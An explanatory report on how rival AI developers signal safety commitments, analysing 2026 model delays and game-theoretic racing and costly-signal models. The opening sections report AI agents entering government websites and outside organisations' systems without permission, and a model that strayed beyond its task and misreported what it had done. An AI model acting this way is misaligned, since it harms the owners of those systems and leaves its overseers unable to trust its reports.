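# How AI developers signal safety commitments and strategic aims to their rivals

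## What is a safety signal between rival AI developers?

A safety signal is any statement or action from which a rival infers how careful an artificial intelligence (AI) developer intends to be. A small number of companies train the most capable AI systems, and they compete for customers, staff, investment and political influence. Most of them warn that such systems could do grave harm, and some say they would move more slowly if their competitors did the same. Each company therefore has reason to study what the others say and do about safety. In 2026 the most conspicuous safety signals were announcements that a company was holding back a model.

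OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent a safety signal on September 28, 2026, when it delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify. The model did not reliably stay within the scope of its task or report accurately what it had done. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents (AI systems that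 carry out tasks on their own) had entered government websites without permission. OpenAI announced the delay one day before AI executives were to meet President Trump and the company was to hold its annual conference for software developers.

A rival might conclude that OpenAI was being cautious at its own expense. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford took that view when he welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but he added that outsiders need a way to determine how a company reaches such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli, another academic the Centre asked, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He meant that withholding it was plainly right, but the comparison also suggests a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI had a technical failure. Even a careless carmaker would hold back such a car if it expected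 buyers to notice the brakes, and an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. A Hebrew commentary, ynet's *עמק הסיליקון גילה שה-AI מסוכן. בדיוק בזמן שנגמר לו הכסף*, extends the suspicion to the whole industry, arguing that talk of safety lets companies present missed targets to investors as responsible caution. Its evidence is mostly the timing of the warnings, which cannot establish why any particular model was late.

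Marketing is another possible motive, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already attributed it to a competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, limited access to its Mythos model to a small group of business customers. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that Altman spoke of "fear-based marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells the shelter. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public in June, which its head of product management credited to better guardrails in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). OpenAI also began with a limited group when it launched the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) likened this to the Mythos release. The similarity doesn't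 establish a motive, since Altman may have been wrong about Anthropic, or both companies may have found that restricted access helps sell their models.

Finally, a rival might suspect an attempt to slow everyone else down. Altman had just joined other executives in calling for slower development, and a company that has stumbled gains if its competitors stop too. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), from a Chinese state-run newspaper, attributed those calls to a wish to maintain "market dominance", because the same companies were still adding computing power and new models. They were, though one would expect the same from a company that sincerely wants to slow down but will not do so alone.

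These explanations are compatible. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", and also describes firms with weak defences against cheaper competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the cynical accounts outright. He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without a commercial stake share the worry: in a survey of 1,580 researchers, over half put the chance of human extinction or a comparable disaster at 10% or more. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but much weaker evidence about conduct, because a person who believes that AI is dangerous may decide to build it before somebody worse does.

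### The developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability. Besides OpenAI, the main ones in the United States are Anthropic, which Dario Amodei co-founded and leads and whose shares began trading in November 2026; Google, with its Gemini models; Meta, with Muse; and Elon Musk's xAI, with Grok. Their closest challengers, many of them Chinese, publish the weights of their models (the learned numbers that determine how a model works) so that others can run and modify them. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla report that put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, while Amodei has written that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Most of these American developers have had safety failures. The timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces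 delay in training company's latest AI model* includes disclosures in 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each broken into outside organisations' systems.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's framework includes a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A rival can compare a developer's decision with the rule the developer wrote beforehand, but the rule may not be firmly binding. In its framework, Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmaps "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

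### The vocabulary of signalling

A signal is a statement or action from which others infer a developer's intentions, whether or not the developer meant to inform them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei had called for slower progress, its rivals could draw conclusions from both the release and the call. Rivals want to know the developer's type, meaning the intentions they cannot observe directly. The two most important types here are the conditional cooperator, which would accept restraint if it expected its rivals to do the same, and the opportunist, which would encourage restraint in others and exploit it. For example, Altman agreed that the industry should slow down, but Anthropic could not see whether OpenAI would do so once Anthropic had.

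Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or abandon without losing anything. Musk's reply to Amodei on the platform X, "Dario is right", is a clear example, since it bound xAI to nothing. Cheap talk may be true, but a liar could say it just as easily. A costly signal is a statement or action that others have reason to believe because the sender gives something up, either now or on breaking a promise. If its account is accurate, Anthropic sent a costly signal when it delayed the pretraining (the initial training stage) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts political and reputational costs as well as financial ones, and distinguishes four kinds of costly signal by how and when the sender incurs the cost. Its brief deals largely with governments, and CSET warns that commercial actors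 may think about these costs differently.

A promise is a credible commitment when others expect the promiser to keep it, because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest or breaking it will be impossible. A developer's promise not to deploy models above some level of capability without better safeguards would be credible if a government agency could block the deployment, which is roughly the power Amodei has asked legislators to create. Most of what developers publish does not meet this standard. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks the companies' commitments, urges them to explain what they plan to do in various situations but to distinguish these plans from binding commitments. A rival who mistakes a plan for a commitment will be too confident that the developer will follow it.

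The remaining two terms, separating and pooling, describe whether a signal reveals a developer's type. A separating signal is one that only one type sends. For example, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models. If it let an outside auditor read the complete log of what the model did in those days, that would be a separating signal, because a developer that was breaking the promise would have to refuse. Pooling is when different types behave alike, so their behaviour doesn't reveal which type they are. The endorsements of a slowdown in September 2026 were probably pooling, since a conditional cooperator would have endorsed the idea out of hope and an opportunist because it expected to profit.

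A signal can require a real sacrifice without distinguishing developers that care about public safety from those that don't. Anthropic said it would use its six-week delay partly to protect its model weights better against theft, but a company with no interest in public safety would also want to protect its most valuable property. Both companies would lose the time, so a rival cannot infer the motive from the delay alone.

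### Safety, competition and capability

A developer's statements about safety can concern three different things: what it will do about safety, such as which tests it will run or what it will refuse to release; what it wants from the competition, such as a lead, a share of the market, influence over the rules or a general slowdown; and how capable its systems are. The record of 2026 gives several reasons not to treat good news about one of these as news about the others.

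In August Anthropic reported that it did not plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than the best of its Mythos line. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company was not slowing development broadly, so a competitor that took the decision as a sign of a slowdown would have been mistaken. Later in the year, according to Inc. Russia, Anthropic told Axios that withholding a model from the public does not by itself make it safe, because risks remain when the company uses it internally.

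The November delay shows the same gap between restraint and pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports it alongside an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A developer can postpone one training run and still be accelerating overall. Both facts matter to a rival, but the acceleration will matter more when the rival is deciding how fast to move.

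Statements about safety also reveal capability, sometimes more clearly than they reveal anything about safety. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra, and that it would therefore expand testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. This was a warning to people such as hospital security staff, but it also gave other developers an estimate, from the best-informed source, of how far OpenAI had got. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI launched the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence, a loose term for systems that match people across most intellectual work), while limiting its strongest cyber functions to a few trusted testers. Rivals could therefore have judged the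 model's capability fairly well from the August statement, but not how long OpenAI would wait to release it.

Direct claims about capability are also hard to interpret. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) notes OpenAI's disclaimer that its scores were the maximum at any level of effort. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told the magazine that companies can quickly re-run tests under different conditions to get better figures, and that OpenAI's technical documentation did not always properly explain how it had run its tests. A competitor that sees a high score therefore has to estimate how well the model would score under ordinary conditions of use.

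A developer's competitive aims are even harder to infer, because very different aims can lead to the same behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure induces others to copy them. He says that this works better for the company in the lead, and concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. On this account Anthropic would pursue the lead for the sake of safety, but a company that cared only about revenue would pursue it too. A rival that watches Anthropic compete hard therefore learns very little about its motive.

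Much the same holds for influence over rules. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed regulation for developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (a measure of the computation used) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The thresholds would exempt small firms but cover Anthropic itself, which counts against the simplest charge of regulatory capture, that an incumbent wants rules to keep others out. In response to Amodei's later proposals, techtrenches.dev's critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that a company trying to reach the frontier would bear the same overhead with a fraction of the money. Whoever is right, a developer's support for a law is evidence of which law it wants, but not of what it would do if the law failed.

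### Several audiences for one statement

A developer's public statements to its rivals also reach customers, investors, employees and governments, any of which can reward or punish it. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic first disclosed the November delay on October 26 in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, and listed it among the risks to the business. Amodei presented it to the public on November 30 as a way for Anthropic to hold itself to a higher standard. The blog's author objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original training date or could confirm that it had moved, but still believes that something did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If that is right, the warning to investors is better evidence of the delay for a competitor than an essay about safety.

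Investors may also reward a company for what was supposed to be a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. It is unclear how much of the rise was due to the essay, because an index provider was adding the company that same day and funds that track its indexes had to buy the shares. But if investors do reward announcements of caution, a delay costs the company less than a rival would calculate from the lost weeks, so it is weaker evidence that the company is willing to make sacrifices.

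Readers can form opposite impressions of the same document, even when it is written for one audience. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* emphasises how much of the S-1 concerns danger, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. CBS News compared the filing with ordinary prospectuses, and Mowshowitz with what Anthropic says elsewhere. He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not pace its development unless the rest of the industry did. A rival who drew the same conclusion and then read about Anthropic's unilateral six-week delay would have to decide whether to revise it or treat the delay as a small exception.

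Employees both receive safety signals and carry them to rivals. Amodei writes that when a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then "become much more interested" in the practice. Those companies hear about it from someone they failed to hire, which is some evidence that the practice attracts recruits. Staff also carry messages that their employers did not choose. Inc. Russia relays an Axios investigation, based on more than two dozen sources, in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, and some thought that management underestimated the risks.

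Governments reacted to the September warnings in incompatible ways. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* reports that Chinese officials spoke of "fearmongering", while President Trump declared himself a sufficient safeguard. This matters to rivals because a developer may choose its words for a government rather than for them. OpenAI's public announcement that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, is compatible with two explanations. If OpenAI mainly wanted something to show at the White House the next day, an opportunist would have done the same, and Anthropic should learn almost nothing from the decision about OpenAI's intentions towards competitors. If OpenAI held the model back because its own researchers objected, Anthropic learns that those researchers can stop a launch.

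CSET notes that several signals sent together can reinforce or contradict one another, and that compatible messages from different leaders can make a commitment more believable. A rival who compares a developer's filing, its essays and its approach to recruits can judge the commitment better than one who has read only the essays. But the comparison helps only if the rival also has some idea of what each audience could do to the developer if it found out it had been misled. A shareholder can sue and an employee can leave, but a competitor may find out only after it has slowed down.

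## When does believing a rival's promise of caution change a developer's conduct?

Believing a rival's promise of caution changes a developer's conduct only if the developer would rather match that caution than exploit it. In a game that illustrates this, two developers each choose between caution and racing without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs, which include everything it cares about, from revenue to its own survival.

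| | Rival is cautious | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the probability that its rival will be cautious. Caution yields 4 if the rival is cautious and nothing if the rival races, so its average payoff is 4*p*. Racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 2 + *p*. Caution therefore does at least as well as racing when *p* is at least 2/3. A promise that raises the developer's estimate from 60% to 70% changes its choice, but a larger increase from 20% to 60% does not, because the estimate remains below 2/3.

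Now suppose that racing against a cautious rival is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would take most of the market. Racing then yields 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, and caution does at least as well only if 4*p* is at least 2 + 3*p*. That would require *p* to be at least 2, which no probability can be, so racing is better whatever the developer believes about its rival. Even a developer that is certain its rival will be cautious gets 5 by racing and 4 by being cautious too.

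The first game is an assurance game, and its payoffs are those of a conditional cooperator. The second is a prisoner's dilemma, and its payoffs are those of an opportunist. If a developer sees a greater than one-third chance that its rival is an opportunist, *p* must be below 2/3, even if the developer expects every conditional cooperator to be cautious, so it will race. A rival that foresees this will race too, so two developers that both wanted the payoff of 4 can end up with 2.

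### Which game are developers in?

The usual argument for racing assumes the second game. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents that argument as a prisoner's dilemma between two actors, then disputes it. It argues that racing increases several risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller rewards than it appears to. The paper also warns against reading much into the exact numbers in such a table. The order of the numbers is enough to tell the two games apart, but the threshold of 2/3 depends on their size.

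In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their technology until they decide to stop, and stopping is final. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies creates a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. While that risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival also stops. The same companies could therefore move from one situation to the other as their systems become more dangerous, and a promise that rivals sensibly ignored one year might influence them the next.

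Some executives say they are already in the first game. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind faced a question about whether he would support pausing, provided all his competitors were certain to do the same. He answered "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer it, though both answers were cheap talk.

Even when both firms want to stop together, they need enough trust to do it. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that the rival is a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium (an outcome in which neither firm gains by changing its plan alone) ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

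*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds a similar division in a model of when to release a system that may be unsafe. Under some conditions, the only equilibrium is for both firms to release too early, because the first to market keeps a larger share. Under others, early release is one of several equilibria, and firms rush because they fear missing out. A promise to wait, if believed, could prevent the rush in the second case but not in the first.

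### Why a believed commitment might slow rivals

Developers can also choose how fast to race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but slows arrival. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, the model starts by assuming that firms see enormous value in being first and that a catastrophe is possible.

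In the model, when the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end badly. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. A developer may therefore be sincere when it says that AGI has negative expected value, even while building it.

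In the same model, a firm has a reason to promise caution. If it can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. This is probably because a firm's own safety work matters most to it if it builds AGI itself. When a rival slows down, the firm becomes more likely to build AGI first, so safety is worth more to it, and it needs less speed to keep the same chance of winning.

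This result depends on several assumptions. Speed and safety must draw on the same resources, so that a firm gains safety by giving up speed. A disaster must harm the winner and the losers alike. Rivals must also believe the commitment before they make their own choice, which raises the question of what a firm could give up to convince them. Finally, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, point out that the firms in this model decide only once. A real developer could promise caution, wait for its rivals to slow down, and then accelerate.

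### How much would rivals slow down?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies such a race and finds a weaker response. In Gan's model, developers choose how much of their computing power to use for capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing developers use 50% of their computing power for research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interest would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

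The racing figures are inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the strength of competition until developers would choose 50%. The calibration therefore shows how strong the incentives would have to be for companies to race this hard, and how much a common rule would then slow them, but it cannot show that they do race this hard.

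Two forces drive the race. One is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. The other is the shared hazard: each of the three developers counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Gan combines them in a hurdle, the reduction in cumulative hazard that a developer demands before it will accept one more month of delay:

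hurdle = *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* the sensitivity of the odds to a month's head start, and *π* the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers, impatience contributes 0.25% a month, the neglected hazard 0.5% and the contest 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Under a common rule only the 0.25% remains, because a delay that applies to everyone doesn't change any developer's odds of winning the prize. The hurdle rises from 5.0% with two developers to 10.6% with four.

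The contest and the danger that developers ignore both make catastrophe more likely in the race than under the common rule, and the contest's share of that gap depends on which of the two is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap. If developers are first made to count the danger they ignore, removing the contest closes only 39%, and the average of the two orders is 65%. The order matters because a developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to every private gain from speed, including the gain from winning. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 69% when it is removed first, 20% when it is removed second and 44% on average, which makes the ignored danger the larger cause on average.

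A developer might convince its rivals that it takes the danger seriously without convincing them that it has stopped wanting to win. In Gan's baseline, developers that accounted for all the danger from their own research but still competed for the prize would face a 33% probability of catastrophe, far below 75% but far above 6%.

If only one of the three developers cuts its research to the common-rule level, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. Smaller acts of restraint may make rivals speed up. When all developers are nearly level, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. This multiple is zero with two developers, so the rival always slows down. It is 3 with three developers, exactly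 Gan's baseline, and 8 with four. A developer whose rival slows down is more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to slow down too. But with three or more developers, each month of head start also now adds more to its chances of winning, which gives it a reason to speed up. This second effect is stronger if the prize is small.

The same reversal appears in the simple game if racing against a cautious rival still yields 5 but mutual racing yields −1. If *p* is the probability that the rival is cautious, caution still yields 4*p*, while racing yields 5*p* − (1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 1. Caution therefore yields at least as much as racing only when *p* is at most 1/2. The developer holds back because it fears that both will race, and a rival's believable promise of caution removes that reason for holding back.

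### Revealing capability and revealing intention

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how a race changes when rivals know each other's capabilities rather than each other's intentions. Each team in the model has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

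Suppose there are two teams, *μ* is 2, and *e* is 1, which makes losing as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each team knows only its own capability, the formulas give a risk of one third. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is about 42%.

The first result comes from weighing the effects of a small cut in safety. When *n* teams are all at safety level *s*, a cut by one team raises its expected payoff by *se*/*μ* per unit cut, because it is more likely to win, and lowers it by 1/*n*, because winning is more dangerous if it would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), which is 1 in the example. When everyone knows everything, the leader sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by *e*. A leader half a point ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and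 one that is barely ahead chooses a level close to 0.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it is never more dangerous for developers to be ignorant of all capabilities, including their own, than to know them. Full disclosure can be safer than private knowledge, where each developer knows only its own capabilities, if enmity is low and skill matters little. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, object that Armstrong and colleagues assume the smallest lead guarantees victory and only the winner creates danger. They model two rivals, which may be firms or states, and find that when chance also affects who wins, disclosure is often safer than private knowledge because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. Rivals who discover that they are close still cut corners on safety, so disclosure is most dangerous in a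 close race that a slight lead would decide.

Armstrong and colleagues consider secrecy about capabilities but not about intentions, since every team in their model has the same known enmity. A developer is more tempted to sacrifice safety when it learns that a rival is close. In an assurance game, it is less tempted when it learns that the rival intends to be cautious, because this raises *p*. One announcement can have both effects. OpenAI's August warning about GPT-6 Astra might have led rivals to speed up if they had believed they were well ahead, and to slow down if they had thought OpenAI reckless.

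When developers can respond to each other over time, knowing a rival's capability also lets them check its promises. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can vary their speed continuously, but each sees the other's progress only after a delay. A firm that secretly abandons a shared pace can build up a lead during that delay, before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues argue for secrecy using a model in which teams choose only once and have no promise to monitor, so their argument does not carry over to developers that do monitor promises. They also note that secrecy can obstruct agreements.

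Gan finds that if every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. They would share one frontier, so none could get ahead, and each would weigh the whole hazard against its own impatience. In *Racing to the Precipice*, being level is dangerous because a small cut in safety is then enough to win the race, but in Gan's open case no developer can win by moving faster. Gan concedes that real publication comes late, leaves some research private, and also informs foreign competitors. Disclosing how much computing power goes to safety would not have the same effect, since it makes no findings public.

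### Which payoffs can a developer or a government change?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. Each corresponds to a quantity in the two-developer game. The table starts from the first game and improves one payoff at a time by one point.

| Condition | Change in the first game | Belief needed for caution to pay |
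|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* itself rises | 2/3, as before |
| Shared upside | Both cautious: 4 becomes 5 | 1/2 |
| Low exposure | Cautious against a racing rival: 0 becomes 1 | 1/2 |
| Low advantage | Racing against a cautious rival: 3 becomes 2 | 1/2 |
| Shared downside | Both racing: 2 becomes 1 | 1/2 |

In the second game, where racing against a cautious rival is worth 5, the conditions are no longer interchangeable. Racing is the better choice however much a developer trusts its rival. Reducing exposure by a point does not change this, because caution is then worth 1 + 3*p* and racing is still worth 2 + 3*p*. A one-point increase in the shared downside does not change it either. Restoring the threshold of 2/3 requires raising the reward for joint caution from 4 to 6 or cutting the reward for exploiting it from 5 to 3.

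Developers have the most influence over trust. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, suggests that companies disclose what they spend on safety, commit publicly to high standards and develop safety benchmarks together. Joint research can also make precautions cheaper, which reduces the advantage of skipping them. The industry can partly influence the shared downside too, meaning the harm that all companies suffer when one fails. After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies created and funded a private regulator to evaluate their plants, because one company's failure had damaged them all.

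Governments have more power over exposure and advantage. OpenAI gives the example of a European directive that required lead-free solder in electronics. Manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that did not, because non-compliant products could not be sold in the European Union. A similar rule for AI would work in either game, provided that it covered every serious competitor. This also gives developers an honest reason to ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita told the Harris School of Public Policy that firms may support common constraints because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

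A measure can improve safety without reducing the advantage of racing. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan expects that it will not slow the race. He calculates that even if every developer raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing developers would raise the share they devote to research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would then fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also set the pace. Rivals should therefore not take a promise to devote more computing power to safety as a promise to slow down.

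### How to tell the games apart

Conditional cooperators that distrust each other race just as opportunists do, so racing alone does not show which game developers are in. A developer's conduct is more revealing once it has good reason to believe that a rival has slowed, provided it remains free to press on. If it accepts a comparable delay for as long as the rival does, caution is probably its best reply to caution. If it does not change pace, a prisoner's dilemma is more likely, and if it accelerates, the rival's restraint may have removed its reason to hold back. A partial slowdown is weak evidence of an assurance game, because the developers in Gan's model also slow somewhat when one of them stops, yet would break a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace.

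Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks offers a small test of this kind. A competitor that postponed a training run in the same period, with no safety failure or chip shortage to explain it, would be behaving like a conditional cooperator. If none does, rivals could be acting opportunistically, but six weeks may also have been too short to matter, or nobody may have believed the delay was real. Only a longer slowdown that rivals could verify would distinguish between these explanations.

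## What makes a signal of caution believable?

A signal of caution is believable if an insincere developer would lose more by sending it than it could gain. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out this logic for job applicants. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but able people may find a degree easier to earn than others. A degree can then require enough study that only they find it worth earning, so the employer can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful.

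Delaying a model can be a believable signal of caution if the delay hurts an opportunist more than a conditional cooperator. Suppose that a conditional cooperator loses 1 point for each month of delay and an opportunist loses 4, and that either type gains 10 if rivals believe the signal and slow down. After *t* months, the conditional cooperator is left with 10 − *t* and the opportunist with 10 − 4*t*. Any delay between 2.5 and 10 months therefore separates the two types, because the conditional cooperator still comes out ahead and the opportunist does not. For example, if rivals believe only developers that wait 3 months, the conditional cooperator will wait and end up with 7, but the opportunist will not wait because it would end up with −2.

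A delay can't distinguish the two types of developer if both lose equally from it, and the commercial loss probably is much the same for both. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that developers recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay shortens a brief period of high earnings, whatever the developer's motives. The difference has to come from what the developer gets in return. A conditional cooperator that loses 4 in revenue might value the reduction in danger at 3, which leaves a net loss of 1. A rival can estimate the lost revenue but cannot directly see how much the developer cares about the danger. It may also mistake wealth for good intentions, since a company with plenty of cash can afford to wait for any reason.

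If the opportunist can gain 30 more by breaking its word later, perhaps by accelerating once its rivals have slowed down, then deceiving them is worth 40, and it will accept any delay shorter than 10 months. The conditional cooperator has the same limit, so no length of delay can distinguish the two. The opportunist loses four times as much as the cooperator for each month of delay, but it also gains four times as much from being believed. Delay can distinguish them only if the ratio of their monthly losses is larger than the ratio of their gains.

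A developer can instead agree to a forfeit that it owes only if it breaks its word. By the time the opportunist considers a breach, it has already incurred the loss from delay, so that loss no longer affects its decision. It compares a gain of 30 with the forfeit, and any forfeit above 30 deters it. A conditional cooperator that keeps its word forfeits nothing. If rivals would detect only half of all breaches, the forfeit has to exceed 60.

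The forfeit alone does not show whether the developer is an opportunist, because an opportunist would also accept it, keep its promise and collect the 10. Rivals would still know what the developer was going to do, which is usually what they need to know. They could also find out whether it is an opportunist by asking for a 3-month delay in addition to the forfeit, because an opportunist would then lose 2 even if it kept its promise.

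### Four kinds of cost

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a state to make a threat believable: it can tie its hands, so that backing down becomes costly, or sink costs at the outset. Kai Quek added installment costs and reducible costs in 2021, and CSET applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) classifies the four by when the sender incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes the amount.

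| Kind of cost | When the developer pays | Effect of its later conduct | A developer's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Anthropic's public promise to wait 14 days before using a new model in research |
| Sunk | Now | None | OpenAI's two-week pause in some training in August 2026 |
| Installment | Later, often in stages | None | Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude chatbot |
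| Reducible | Now | It can recover some of the cost | Spending on models whose inner workings people can interpret |

In Quek's military examples, building a base in an ally's territory is a sunk cost, and maintaining it is an installment cost. Building bomb shelters is a reducible cost, because the lives they save offset part of the expense if the state goes to war. The cost of making AI models interpretable is similar. A developer that intends to check its systems carefully recovers more of that cost than one that plans to skip the checks, because interpretability makes checking cheaper.

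Real signals don't always fit one category. A developer that holds back a finished model can usually release it at any time, so it has not committed itself to future installments. Rivals learn only that it has been willing to wait so far. A public promise ties a developer's hands only if somebody will punish a breach. If customers and investors wouldn't react to one, Anthropic's 14-day promise is close to cheap talk.

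In the numerical example, the delay is a sunk or installment cost and the forfeit ties the developer's hands. A refundable deposit would be a reducible cost. Like the forfeit, it deters a breach provided the developer stands to lose more than 30, but nobody has to collect the money afterwards because the developer has already paid it.

### OpenAI's system card and Anthropic's delay

One of CSET's case studies covers the system card that OpenAI published when it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card describes a model's risks and the tests for them. Researchers received it well, but it largely failed as a broader signal of commitment to safety because OpenAI had released ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview" based on a model that its customers already used, which is presumably why it saw no need for such detailed testing. Competitors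 saw ChatGPT as a threat, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster, the kind of reaction that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. One lesson in CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* is that not all signals are intentional, and ChatGPT's release was plainly a stronger signal to Google than the system card.

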